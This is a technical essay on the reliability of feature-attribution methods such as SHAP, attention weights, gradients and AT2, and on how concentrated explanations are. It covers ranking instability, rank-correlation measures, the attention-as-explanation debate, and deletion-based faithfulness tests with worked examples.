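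Separate error bars can also hide a reliable order. Suppose one score ranges from 4 to 6 and another from 3 to 5, but the same source of error moves both, so the first is always 1 higher. The order never changes even though the ranges overlap. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), which studies uncertainty in the outputs of a tree's leaves, therefore recommends comparing two features under the same leaf values. If features next to each other in the ranking still can't be separated, it suggests reporting them in tiers.

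### Retraining the model

All these ranges describe one trained model. Training it again can change the order too, especially when inputs are correlated and the model can use either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no overall ranking can then have all of these properties:

- it matches the order of importance in each trained model;
- it stays the same after retraining;
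- it ranks every pair of features without ties.

Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A ranking of these two inputs must then change between the models, contradict one of them, or report a tie.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two features are interchangeable, either one is equally likely to rank higher after retraining. They recommend averaging the SHAP importances from several models. If the difference between two features has a mean of $\Delta$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across models, they recommend using at least $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. At that minimum, $\Delta$ is 1.645 standard errors, so the averaged order is wrong about 5% of the time. When $\sigma$ is three times $\Delta$, the formula gives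 25 models.

How much this matters depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know whether income or debt better predicts default shouldn't trust the order from one model. A rejected applicant needs to know about only the model that scored them, and the ranking can be perfectly accurate for that model. Caraker and colleagues still see a problem for lenders, because the main reason given in a rejection letter could depend on the random seed used in training.

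### Split words

A ranking also depends on the units that the software ranks. Suppose a model splits "unwatchable" into four pieces that each get 17.5% of the total score, while "plot" stays whole and gets 30%. "Plot" would rank first, even though the pieces of "unwatchable" add up to 70%. A display limited to the top two would show "plot" and one piece of "unwatchable", which together have 47.5% of the total.

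Adding up the scores of a word's pieces is natural for integrated gradients, because those scores add up to a change in the output. Adding is less clearly right for attention weights. If every token gets a small amount of attention regardless of content, the sum counts that amount four times for a word split into four pieces. Taking the average or the maximum avoids this, but either rule would put "plot" back in first place. An analyst should therefore choose the rule before looking at the ranking, and show both the sum and the average when they give different top words.

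The signs of the pieces' scores also matter. If a word's two pieces score +0.5 and −0.4, they add up to 0.1, which is the word's net contribution. Their absolute scores add up to 0.9, which measures the total size of the contributions regardless of direction. The net contribution is usually better for ranking words by their effect on the prediction.

### Averaged rankings

A model with ten inputs might depend on exactly one of them in each case, with each input being the decisive one equally often. Every individual explanation then gives one input 100%, but the average over all cases gives each input 10%, so the effective number of inputs rises from 1 to 10. Someone who saw only the overall ranking would conclude that the model combines many weak signals, when it uses one decisive signal at a time.

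The order in such a ranking is also mostly due to chance. Two inputs may be decisive equally often in the long run, but in a random sample of 100 cases, one could easily be decisive 14 times and the other 6 times. A bar chart of that sample would show the first as more than twice as important as the second.

An input can have the highest average score even if another input outscores it in almost every case. Suppose one input scores 50 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.5, and another scores 0.4 in every case. The first ranks higher on average, but the second scores higher in 99% of cases. A hospital that wants to know what drives rare, extreme predictions should look at the average, while a doctor who wants to know what usually matters should look at how often each input ranks first.

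Converting the scores to shares before averaging gives every case equal weight. In the last example, the second input would then rank first, with an average share of about 99%. Neither version shows whether individual explanations are sharp, so the analyst should report the typical effective number for single cases next to the overall ranking.

### Comparing two rankings

Researchers often check an explanation by comparing its ranking of the inputs with another method's. A common measure is Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation. Without ties, it is the fraction of input pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

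Every pair of inputs counts equally, so when there are many inputs, the unimportant ones dominate the correlation. Suppose two methods agree on the top two words of a 20-word sentence, in the same order, and rank the other 18 at random. Of the 190 pairs, 37 include a top word, and the methods agree on all of them. Agreements and disagreements among the other 153 cancel out on average, so the expected correlation is $37/190 = 0.19$. If the top two words hold 90% of the total score, the methods agree on nearly everything that matters despite this low correlation.

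Longer texts make this worse. In a 179-token review, two rankings that agreed perfectly on the top ten tokens but ordered the rest at random would have an expected correlation of only 0.11.

Two rankings can be highly correlated even when they put different words first. For example, moving the top word in a ranking of 20 to tenth place reverses only 9 of the 190 word pairs, so the correlation between the original and changed rankings is 0.91.

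Top-$k$ overlap, the fraction of the top $k$ inputs that two lists share, ignores the tail but depends on the choice of $k$. In the 20-word example, the overlap is 100% for the top two words. For the top five, each method adds three words at random, so the expected overlap falls to 50%. The overlap expected by chance also depends on the number of inputs. Two random lists share half of their top five on average if there are ten inputs, but only 5% if there are a hundred.

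Neither measure works well for flat scores. Reversing the order of the inputs in the flat list, where shares run from 10.9% to 9.1%, gives a correlation of −1, the lowest possible value. But no share changes by more than 1.8 points, and the two lists still overlap on 95% of the total, so the correlation does not mean that the methods give opposite explanations.

As a compromise, Hwang and colleagues use rank-biased overlap, which averages the overlap for the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, with weights that shrink down the list. This removes the need for a single cut-off, though the analyst still has to choose how fast the weights shrink. Because it uses only ranks, it can also exaggerate disagreement between flat lists. Comparing the shares themselves would reveal that problem.

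### The debate over attention

A well-known dispute over attention turned partly on these measures. In 2019, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with other scores in recurrent networks, mainly for text classification and question answering. They computed Kendall's $\tau$ between the attention weights and a gradient score, and between the attention weights and the change in the output when they left out one word at a time. (Their gradient score is the absolute value of gradient times input, with the attention weights held fixed.)

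Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied with further experiments on six of the same classification tasks. One experiment replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights to test whether the network needed attention at all. The table combines the two sets of results. Each correlation column gives the averages for the two classes, and F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

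| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent network | Same, simple network | F1, learned attention | F1, equal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| AG News | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
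| Anemia (hospital notes) | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The simple network processes each word separately before the attention step, so a weight on a position is a weight on one word. Jain and Wallace think the recurrent network has lower correlations because it mixes information from different words before that step, and the difference between the two columns supports this explanation.

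"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that unimportant words may have lowered the correlations between attention and the other scores, and that the methods might agree on the top few words. It argues that noise from unimportant words should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was higher by about 0.2 to 0.25 on average. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because gradients and leave-one-out scores both measure how the output responds to a word, so they may agree about the unimportant words in a way that attention doesn't.

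The IMDb correlation of 0.37 also reflects more agreement than it seems to. The average review has 179 tokens, so a handful of top words can't produce that correlation alone. It requires a fair amount of agreement among lower-ranked words, but doesn't show that the top words match.

Jain and Wallace's other experiments changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had a large share of the attention. They also constructed very different weights that gave almost the same output. In one negative review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the constructed weights favoured "was". They concluded that a sharp attention map can't show that the highlighted word was responsible for the prediction.

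Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. The network learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights constructed separately for each review don't come from any model that someone could have trained. They also argued that attention may provide *an* explanation, even if it isn't the only one.

The experiment with equal weights shows that some of the tasks were poor tests. Attention made almost no difference on the two news tasks, one of which had the lowest correlations in the table. If a network doesn't need its attention weights, it is unsurprising that they are only weakly related to the prediction.

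They then gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On the Diabetes task, this network had an F1 of 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, and 0.75 with those from the recurrent network. The weights therefore contain useful information about which words matter. But this result is for a whole dataset and doesn't show that the ranking for any one patient is correct.

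Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, and often succeeded. On IMDb, such a model matched the original's F1 of about 0.90 with substantially different attention weights. When they gave an imitating model's attention weights to the simpler network, that network's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.70. Despite their titles, both sides accept that different attention maps can accompany the same prediction.

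### Agreement as a test

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, questioned whether agreement with other methods is a sensible test of attention. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP (which builds on integrated gradients) and Deep-SHAP (which builds on DeepLIFT) on five datasets. They used raw attention weights for a recurrent network and attention rollout for DistilBERT. The table gives the lowest and highest average Kendall's $\tau$ among the datasets.

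| Pair of methods | DistilBERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and any other method | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.32 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |

For DistilBERT, attention's agreement with the other methods isn't unusually low. Even the two versions of SHAP hardly agree, although both are meant to estimate the same kind of quantity. The only fairly high correlations are between methods that share most of their calculation. Neely and colleagues therefore argue that no existing method can serve as the standard for the others, and that there may be no single ideal ranking.

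They also show a sentence that calls a film "about as interesting as an insurance commercial". Its heat maps look similar, and nearly all the methods highlight "technically", but the average correlation is 0.01. They blame the correlation measure for the low value, which is partly fair. But the sentence has only about 15 tokens, so if the methods agreed on the top two and ranked the rest at random, the expected correlation would be 0.26. A value of 0.01 suggests that the methods also disagreed near the top, and that the heat maps made them look more alike than they were.

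Disagreement can remain even with a top-$k$ measure. Neely and colleagues cite work by Krishna and colleagues that found widespread disagreement with both fixed and variable $k$, and they add that $k$ is hard to choose consistently across models and tasks. Their case against using agreement to test correctness is strong, but comparing methods still helps find predictions that need a closer look.

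### Trust in short explanations

Neely and colleagues suggest asking people whether an explanation fits human intuition for the task. This can show whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is accurate. If a model has learned to rely on a hospital's name instead of a patient's symptoms, a doctor will find a false explanation that lists symptoms more plausible than the accurate one.

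Wiegreffe and Pinter cite earlier research in which explanations produced after the prediction increased people's trust in a system. This finding doesn't show that short explanations increase trust more than long ones, or that people who trust a system more make better decisions.

A study of short explanations should measure trust and accuracy separately, because a short explanation can raise both without helping people notice when the model is wrong. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. People who see a long explanation accept 70% of its answers, whether right or wrong, and choose the opposite answer otherwise. Their accuracy is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$. If a short explanation raises acceptance to 90%, accuracy rises to 74%, but people also accept 90% of the model's mistakes instead of 70%.

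## Testing whether the short list or the long list is right

If one method credits a prediction to a single word and another spreads the credit over the whole sentence, an analyst can check both against the model. The usual check is to remove the words each explanation ranks highest, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes.

### Removing the top inputs, or keeping only them

Let $T_k$ be the $k$ inputs that an explanation ranks highest. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the output after removing them, and *sufficiency* is the drop after removing everything else:

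$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T_k)$$

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes comprehensiveness as a test of whether the top tokens are necessary, and sufficiency as a test of whether they are nearly enough by themselves. The sufficiency score is confusing because a low number means the top tokens suffice, so a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

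Analysts usually repeat the test for several values of $k$ and average the results. They also need a baseline, since removing words in any order will eventually change the output. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth's climate and weather, compares the integrated gradients order with a random order and with one based on the size of the input values. The size-based order is a useful control because methods that multiply by the input can give large values high scores just because they are large.

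These tests use the scores only to choose which inputs to remove. They can show how many inputs a prediction depends on, but not whether the sizes of the scores are accurate.

Ranking words by the absolute size of their scores can distort the results when some scores are negative. In the review "the film was long but superb", with the attention weights held fixed, the products of weight and value are 0.80 for "superb", −0.15 for "long" and 0.10 for "film". The top two by absolute size are "superb" and "long", and removing both lowers the output from 0.75 to 0.10, so comprehensiveness is 0.65. The top two by attention weight are "superb" and "film", and removing those lowers the output to −0.15, so comprehensiveness is 0.90. Attention also scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with −0.15 against 0.10. The products score worse on both measures even though they give each word's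 exact contribution in this model, because they correctly rank "long", which lowers the output, above "film". Ranking by signed scores avoids this problem because it puts "superb" and "film" on top, as attention does.

### Same order, different shapes

Delbianco and Tohmé give an example of how little a deletion test reveals about concentration. They fitted a linear model to the prices of 807 mobile phones and explained it with average absolute SHAP values, LIME, and each feature's share of the variance in the predictions. To compute the variance shares, they let some features vary, held the others at a baseline, and measured how much the predictions still varied. They then divided the total variance using either the Shapley formula or the *nucleolus*, a rule that minimizes the largest amount by which any group of features' own variance exceeds its combined share. In the phone model, the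 two rules give the same shares.

The paper's second model uses 15 features to predict the size of retail orders. The deletion score is the average absolute change in the prediction as features go back to the baseline one by one.

| Model | Method | Deletion score | Gini index | 80% count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | variance shares | 0.980 | 0.616 | 3 |
| Phones | SHAP | 0.980 | 0.556 | 3 |
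| Phones | LIME | 0.980 | 0.531 | 3 |
| Phones | random order | 0.666 | | |
| Retail orders | nucleolus | 0.412 | 0.587 | 6 |
| Retail orders | Shapley shares of variance | 0.380 | 0.581 | 6 |
| Retail orders | TreeSHAP | 0.390 | 0.257 | 10 |
| Retail orders | random order | 0.325 | | |

In the phone model, all three methods rank the features identically, so their deletion scores are the same. The variance shares are more concentrated largely because variance involves squares. If two uncorrelated features have the same spread and one has twice the other's coefficient, its average absolute SHAP value is twice as large, but its share of the variance is four times as large.

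TreeSHAP gives a much flatter list for the retail model, with ten features needed to reach 80% of the total. Its deletion score is still slightly better than that of the Shapley shares of variance, which are far more concentrated. The nucleolus has the best score and is also the most concentrated, so these results don't favour either short or long lists in general. Even a faithful explanation of the retail model would describe a model that has learned nothing useful, since it does slightly worse on new data than predicting the average.

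Delbianco and Tohmé also propose a check on the sizes of the scores. Customer rating, storage and battery capacity can alone produce about 90% of the variance in the phone model's predictions, but their SHAP shares total only about 86%. They conclude that SHAP gives this group too little credit. That conclusion assumes the shares should divide up the variance. Average absolute SHAP values measure how far a feature typically moves a prediction, so there is no strong reason to expect a group's SHAP share to be at least as large as the share of variance it can produce alone.

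### Unnatural inputs

Deleting "superb" from the review leaves "the film was long but", a sentence no one would write. If the output changes, the word may have been important, or the model may be unreliable on text unlike its training data.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises several attempts to separate these causes. One of them, ROAR, removes the top inputs from the data and retrains the model so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. However, this tests a new model, which may have learned to use other inputs in place of the missing ones. ROAD avoids retraining by filling the gaps with plausible values. Its developers also showed that the shape of a gap can reveal the answer. For instance, removing exactly the pixels that form a handwritten 3 leaves a hole shaped like a 3.

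Test results can also depend on what replaces the deleted inputs. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the baseline that replaced the deleted pixels. Many text studies replace words with a mask token or another filler instead of deleting them. This keeps the text the same length, but it raises the same question of which replacement is neutral.

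This problem is worse for short lists. If an explanation lists two words from a 100-word review, the comprehensiveness test removes those two words, while the sufficiency test removes the other 98. A poor sufficiency score could mean that the list is too short, or that no model would behave normally on the two remaining words.

Redundancy creates the opposite risk. Mihaila (2026) points out in *Learning to Explain* that a network may keep its prediction after losing an important feature because another route through the network makes up for it. A small drop after a deletion therefore doesn't show that the input was unimportant.

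### A message hidden in irrelevant text

Researchers can also build inputs for which they already know what matters. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid a short message in a long irrelevant passage. The message gave a password, such as "Yin", for entering a made-up zone, and a question at the end asked for it. After checking that the model answered correctly, they scored every input token for its effect on the answer. They then calculated the *hit ratio*, the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt (the general instructions at the start), the hidden message and the question.

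They used mainly Llama-2-7B, with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, and went up to 10,000 tokens with two other models. Besides the gradient methods, they tested:

- TokenSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for tokens;
- TDD, which is based on the model's distribution over output tokens;
- AtMan, which disturbs the attention to a token and measures the effect;
- AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head;
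- ABO, their own method, which learns a bonus for each token's attention logits that makes the answer more likely, with a penalty that favours few large bonuses.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Gradient × input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| TDD | 15.6% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
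| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 15.4% |

Even in the shortest contexts, the existing methods put more than half of the score on irrelevant tokens. At 10,000 tokens, they misplaced over 90% of it, while ABO misplaced about 85%. In a heat map from AT2, much of the misplaced score went to common function words and punctuation. The gradient results are the most surprising, given the method's reputation for picking out one or two words. In long contexts, gradient scores were barely better than giving every token the same score, and at 4,000 tokens gradient times input was slightly worse than equal scoring.

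Most of the fall in hit ratio with length is due to arithmetic rather than a loss of accuracy. The hit ratio for equal scores implies that about 72 tokens were relevant in Mistral's prompts at every length. If each of these gets ten times the score of an irrelevant token, the ranking is perfect, but the hit ratio is 44% in a 1,000-token prompt and 7% in a 10,000-token one, because the irrelevant tokens' small scores add up, as they do when softmax attention disperses.

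To remove this effect, we can compare the average score of a relevant token with that of an irrelevant one. For AT2 on Mistral, this ratio rose from 3.3 at 1,000 tokens to 8.2 at 10,000, and for the gradient norm it rose from 1.5 to 1.6. So on this model, neither method became worse at telling relevant tokens from irrelevant ones, even though the tails of their lists grew with the text.

The hit ratio therefore depends on the sizes of the scores, unlike deletion tests, and it is higher when the scores are concentrated on a few inputs. In the invented example with 10,000 tokens, squaring every score would raise the hit ratio from 7% to 42% without adding any information. ABO's penalty probably raises its hit ratio somewhat in the same way.

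A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues depends only on the order. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from a set of long question-answering prompts and measured how often the model still answered correctly. With half of the tokens gone, Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 79.6% when the gradient norm chose the tokens, and 45.5% with the uninformative baseline. With 90% gone, the figures were 41.0% and 3.6%, against 56.0% for AT2 and 65.1% for ABO. The gradient norm can thus rank tokens usefully even though its total score is spread over almost everything. (This comparison involves different models and questions from the hidden-message test, so it isn't exact.)

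The supposed right answer also has a weakness, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the irrelevant text has no effect on the output. That text doesn't contain the password, but the model may still use its punctuation or other tokens to organise processing, as happens with attention sinks. Scores on such tokens are useless to someone looking for the password, but they could still be faithful to the model.

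### Peaks in a synthetic spectrum

In *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships*, Slautin and colleagues ran a simpler test. They generated noisy curves with three separate peaks and trained a small transformer with one attention layer to predict the height of the first peak. Only the region around that peak matters for the answer.

Attention and SHAP both gave narrow lists in the right place, so attention doesn't always spread. Slautin and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each list of scores and compared its centre with the true position. Attention showed more precisely where the model got its information, with an average error of 0.08 and a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 for SHAP. SHAP was better at reflecting how much the peak changed the prediction, because its scores grew with the height of the peak while the attention scores didn't.

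Both methods highlighted the right location, but the width of the highlighted region had no consistent relation to the true width of the peak. Slautin and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the fit. A reader couldn't have used the spread of the scores to tell a narrow peak from a broad one.

Attention's success here may not carry over to language models, because the network was small and the peaks never overlapped. The same study also used real data, microscope images of a thin film. When the model predicted one of the film's properties, attention was slightly concentrated on the centre of each image and SHAP was almost flat, but the right answer in that case is unknown.

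### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attribution scores using edits with a known effect. Instead of scoring words, they scored features that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from the activity inside GPT-2 Small. They added a clause with a clear sentiment to one set of sentences and deleted the only sentiment word from another. They then checked whether the scores picked out the features that the edit had changed.

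The methods had an AUROC of 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, where random guessing would score 0.5. The low deletion score makes sense because a feature that is no longer active contributes little to the model's output on the edited sentence. An explanation can therefore omit the feature whose absence changed the output. For instance, if a reviewer doesn't praise the acting, there is no word to highlight.

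SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input also agreed with each other much better than with the measured effects of changing the features. Their rank correlations with each other were between 0.42 and 0.80, while their correlations with the size of the effects were at most 0.28. Part of this gap arises because the scores and the effects involve different outputs. The scores explain a small classifier that Xie and Al-Moubayed trained on the features, but they measured the effects on GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

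### Attention, gradients and Shapley values on text

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) compared the three kinds of score on BERT classifiers by replacing the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens with a mask token, or by keeping only those tokens. Each cell gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better).

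| Scores | SST-2 (film review sentences) | IMDb (film reviews) | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070, 0.279 | 0.039, 0.302 | 0.020, 0.296 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134, 0.221 | 0.133, 0.237 | 0.087, 0.208 |
| The same attention × its gradient | 0.227, 0.153 | 0.236, 0.208 | 0.144, 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219, 0.149 | 0.178, 0.179 | 0.163, 0.160 |

Attention averaged over all heads and layers did better than random scores everywhere, but clearly worse than SHAP. Multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight closed most of the gap. The weights contain information about which tokens matter, but a plain average mixes it with a lot of attention that has no effect on the output.

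SHAP has an advantage in this test because both SHAP and the test mask tokens. It may also be at a disadvantage, because Eggen and colleagues rank tokens by absolute score but measure the signed drop, which penalises SHAP for finding words that count against the prediction. The gradient-weighted scores contain no such words because the method discards negative gradients, which may be one reason they score higher than SHAP on comprehensiveness for IMDb.

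Results for larger language models are less clear. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. They built on an older test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its score (on a scale from 0 to 1) and blanks out the rest. In the older test, lists with higher average scores could do better just by keeping more of the text. On IMDb, random scores kept an expected 80 words, while plain gradients kept 21 and the last layer's attention kept 17.

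The corrected test raises all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. This makes the comparison fairer but removes much of the information about how concentrated the scores are. For example, the scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 give the top input 57% of the total, while their squares give it 76%. The test treats these two lists as identical because the powers it chooses turn both into the same final scores.

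Attention, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients were almost tied on sufficiency, averaging 0.49 to 0.50 for one model and about 0.46 to 0.47 for the other. Higher is better, and random scores got 0.43 and 0.37. On comprehensiveness, attention was well behind the three gradient methods in one model and slightly ahead in the other. The large gap comes from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ. Without it, attention would have averaged 0.57 and the gradient methods 0.54 to 0.55.

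Huang and Chan also found that most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. If a few top words were enough for the prediction, a good method should have beaten random scores even when little text was left. They note that the model may need the context to do the task at all, or the methods may have ranked the top words wrongly. Either way, this is some evidence against trusting very short lists for these models.

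Several details of the test can change which method looks better. *ICE* (2026), an evaluation of attention and gradient scores in seven language models and six languages, found that the results depended on how the test removed words. For the model LFM2 in French, gradients had a faithfulness score of 73.4% and attention 59.6%. For Qwen in German, attention was slightly ahead, with 82.7% against 80.4%. The differences it measured were also smaller on long texts, falling from 11.8% on the single sentences of SST-2 to less than 2.1% on the full reviews of IMDb, so a study that uses only long texts could conclude that the choice of method hardly matters.

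### Learning which attention heads to use

If some attention heads carry useful information and others don't, an analyst could try to learn which are which. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this with AT2. The method gives each head $h$ one coefficient $\theta_h$ and scores a piece of the input $i$ by

$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h A_{hi}$$

where $A_{hi}$ is the attention that the head pays to that piece, averaged over the tokens of the answer.

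To learn the coefficients, they blocked 32 random halves of the input for each of 2,000 examples and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining pieces predicted those changes as well as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. Scoring a new example then takes less than half the time of a single run.

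Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They measured how much the log-probability of the answer dropped after removing the five highest-scoring pieces of the input. They also removed random sets of pieces many times and computed the rank correlation between the summed scores of the remaining pieces and the actual probability of the answer. This correlation depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, which addresses the main weakness of ordinary deletion tests, that they use only the order.

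AT2 beat both average attention and gradient norms on these measures. It performed about as well as a method that measures effects directly by repeatedly removing parts of each new example, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was quite inaccurate. The coefficients still worked when the training examples came from a different dataset.

The same attention weights can produce a flat or a concentrated explanation, depending on how the heads are weighted. Suppose one head gives "superb" 50% of its attention and the other five words 10% each, and a second head gives "superb" 10% and the others 18% each. Averaging the two heads gives an effective number of inputs of 5.7 out of 6, which is nearly flat. Using only the first head lowers it to 4.5. Multiplying the first head by 1.8 and the second by −1, then adding them, gives "superb" a score of 0.8 and every other word zero.

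AT2 is strong evidence against the general claim that attention cannot explain a prediction. Attention weights can predict the effect of removing parts of the input if the method first learns how to combine the heads. The earlier criticism still applies to raw or averaged weights, because the weights alone don't show which heads to trust. AT2 has to learn this from the effects of removing inputs.

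There are two reasons not to conclude more than this. First, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove a piece of text by blocking attention to it, and attention weights should be best at predicting the effects of that kind of change. Second, predicting an effect doesn't show how the model produces it. A head could have a high coefficient because its attention tends to fall on the right words, while other heads produce the effect.

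Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that attention affects a model's answer. They put three conflicting passwords in one prompt, and the model answered with the first. When they gradually increased the attention logits of the message containing the second password, that password's probability rose from about 14% to 40% and the model's answer changed.

Mihaila also trains a small network to combine attention heads, but trains it to predict the words that people mark as important. In a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness, the network matched human choices better than 13 other methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. On the film review sentences, for example, its F1 was 0.40, compared with 0.35 for the best alternative.

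### A check on the six-word review

The review "the film was long but superb" is short enough to test completely. Its attention weights are nearly even, which suggests a long list, but the products of weight and value suggest a short one. The table shows the output after removing some words, first with the remaining words' attention weights held fixed and then with them recomputed.

| Words removed | Output, fixed attention | Output, recomputed attention |
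|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| superb | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| the other five | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| film, long | 0.80 | 1.23 |
| the, was | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| superb, film | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| superb, long | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Removing "superb" turns a positive prediction slightly negative under both rules, and removing any other single word does not. If each of the six words had contributed 0.125, removing any one would have left 0.625, and a long list would have been right.

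With fixed attention, removing the other five words barely changes the output. This result and the change of sign after removing "superb" together support the short list. Neither would be enough alone, because a word can be necessary without being sufficient, like one input of a logical AND, or sufficient without being necessary, like one input of a logical OR.

Removing words in pairs can reveal redundant words, where the prediction changes only if both are removed. This example has no such pair. Removing any of the ten pairs that exclude "superb" doesn't make the output negative, and with fixed attention the effect of removing any pair is the sum of the two separate effects. The low-scoring words still matter somewhat, because removing "long" along with "superb" makes the prediction weakly positive again.

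The result for the tail changes when attention is recomputed. Keeping only "superb" raises the output from 0.75 to 4.00, and the predicted chance that the review is positive from 68% to 98%. The other five words lower the output, mostly by taking attention away from "superb". The short list is therefore enough to explain why the model called the review positive, but an explanation of why it was only 68% sure has to include the rest of the sentence.
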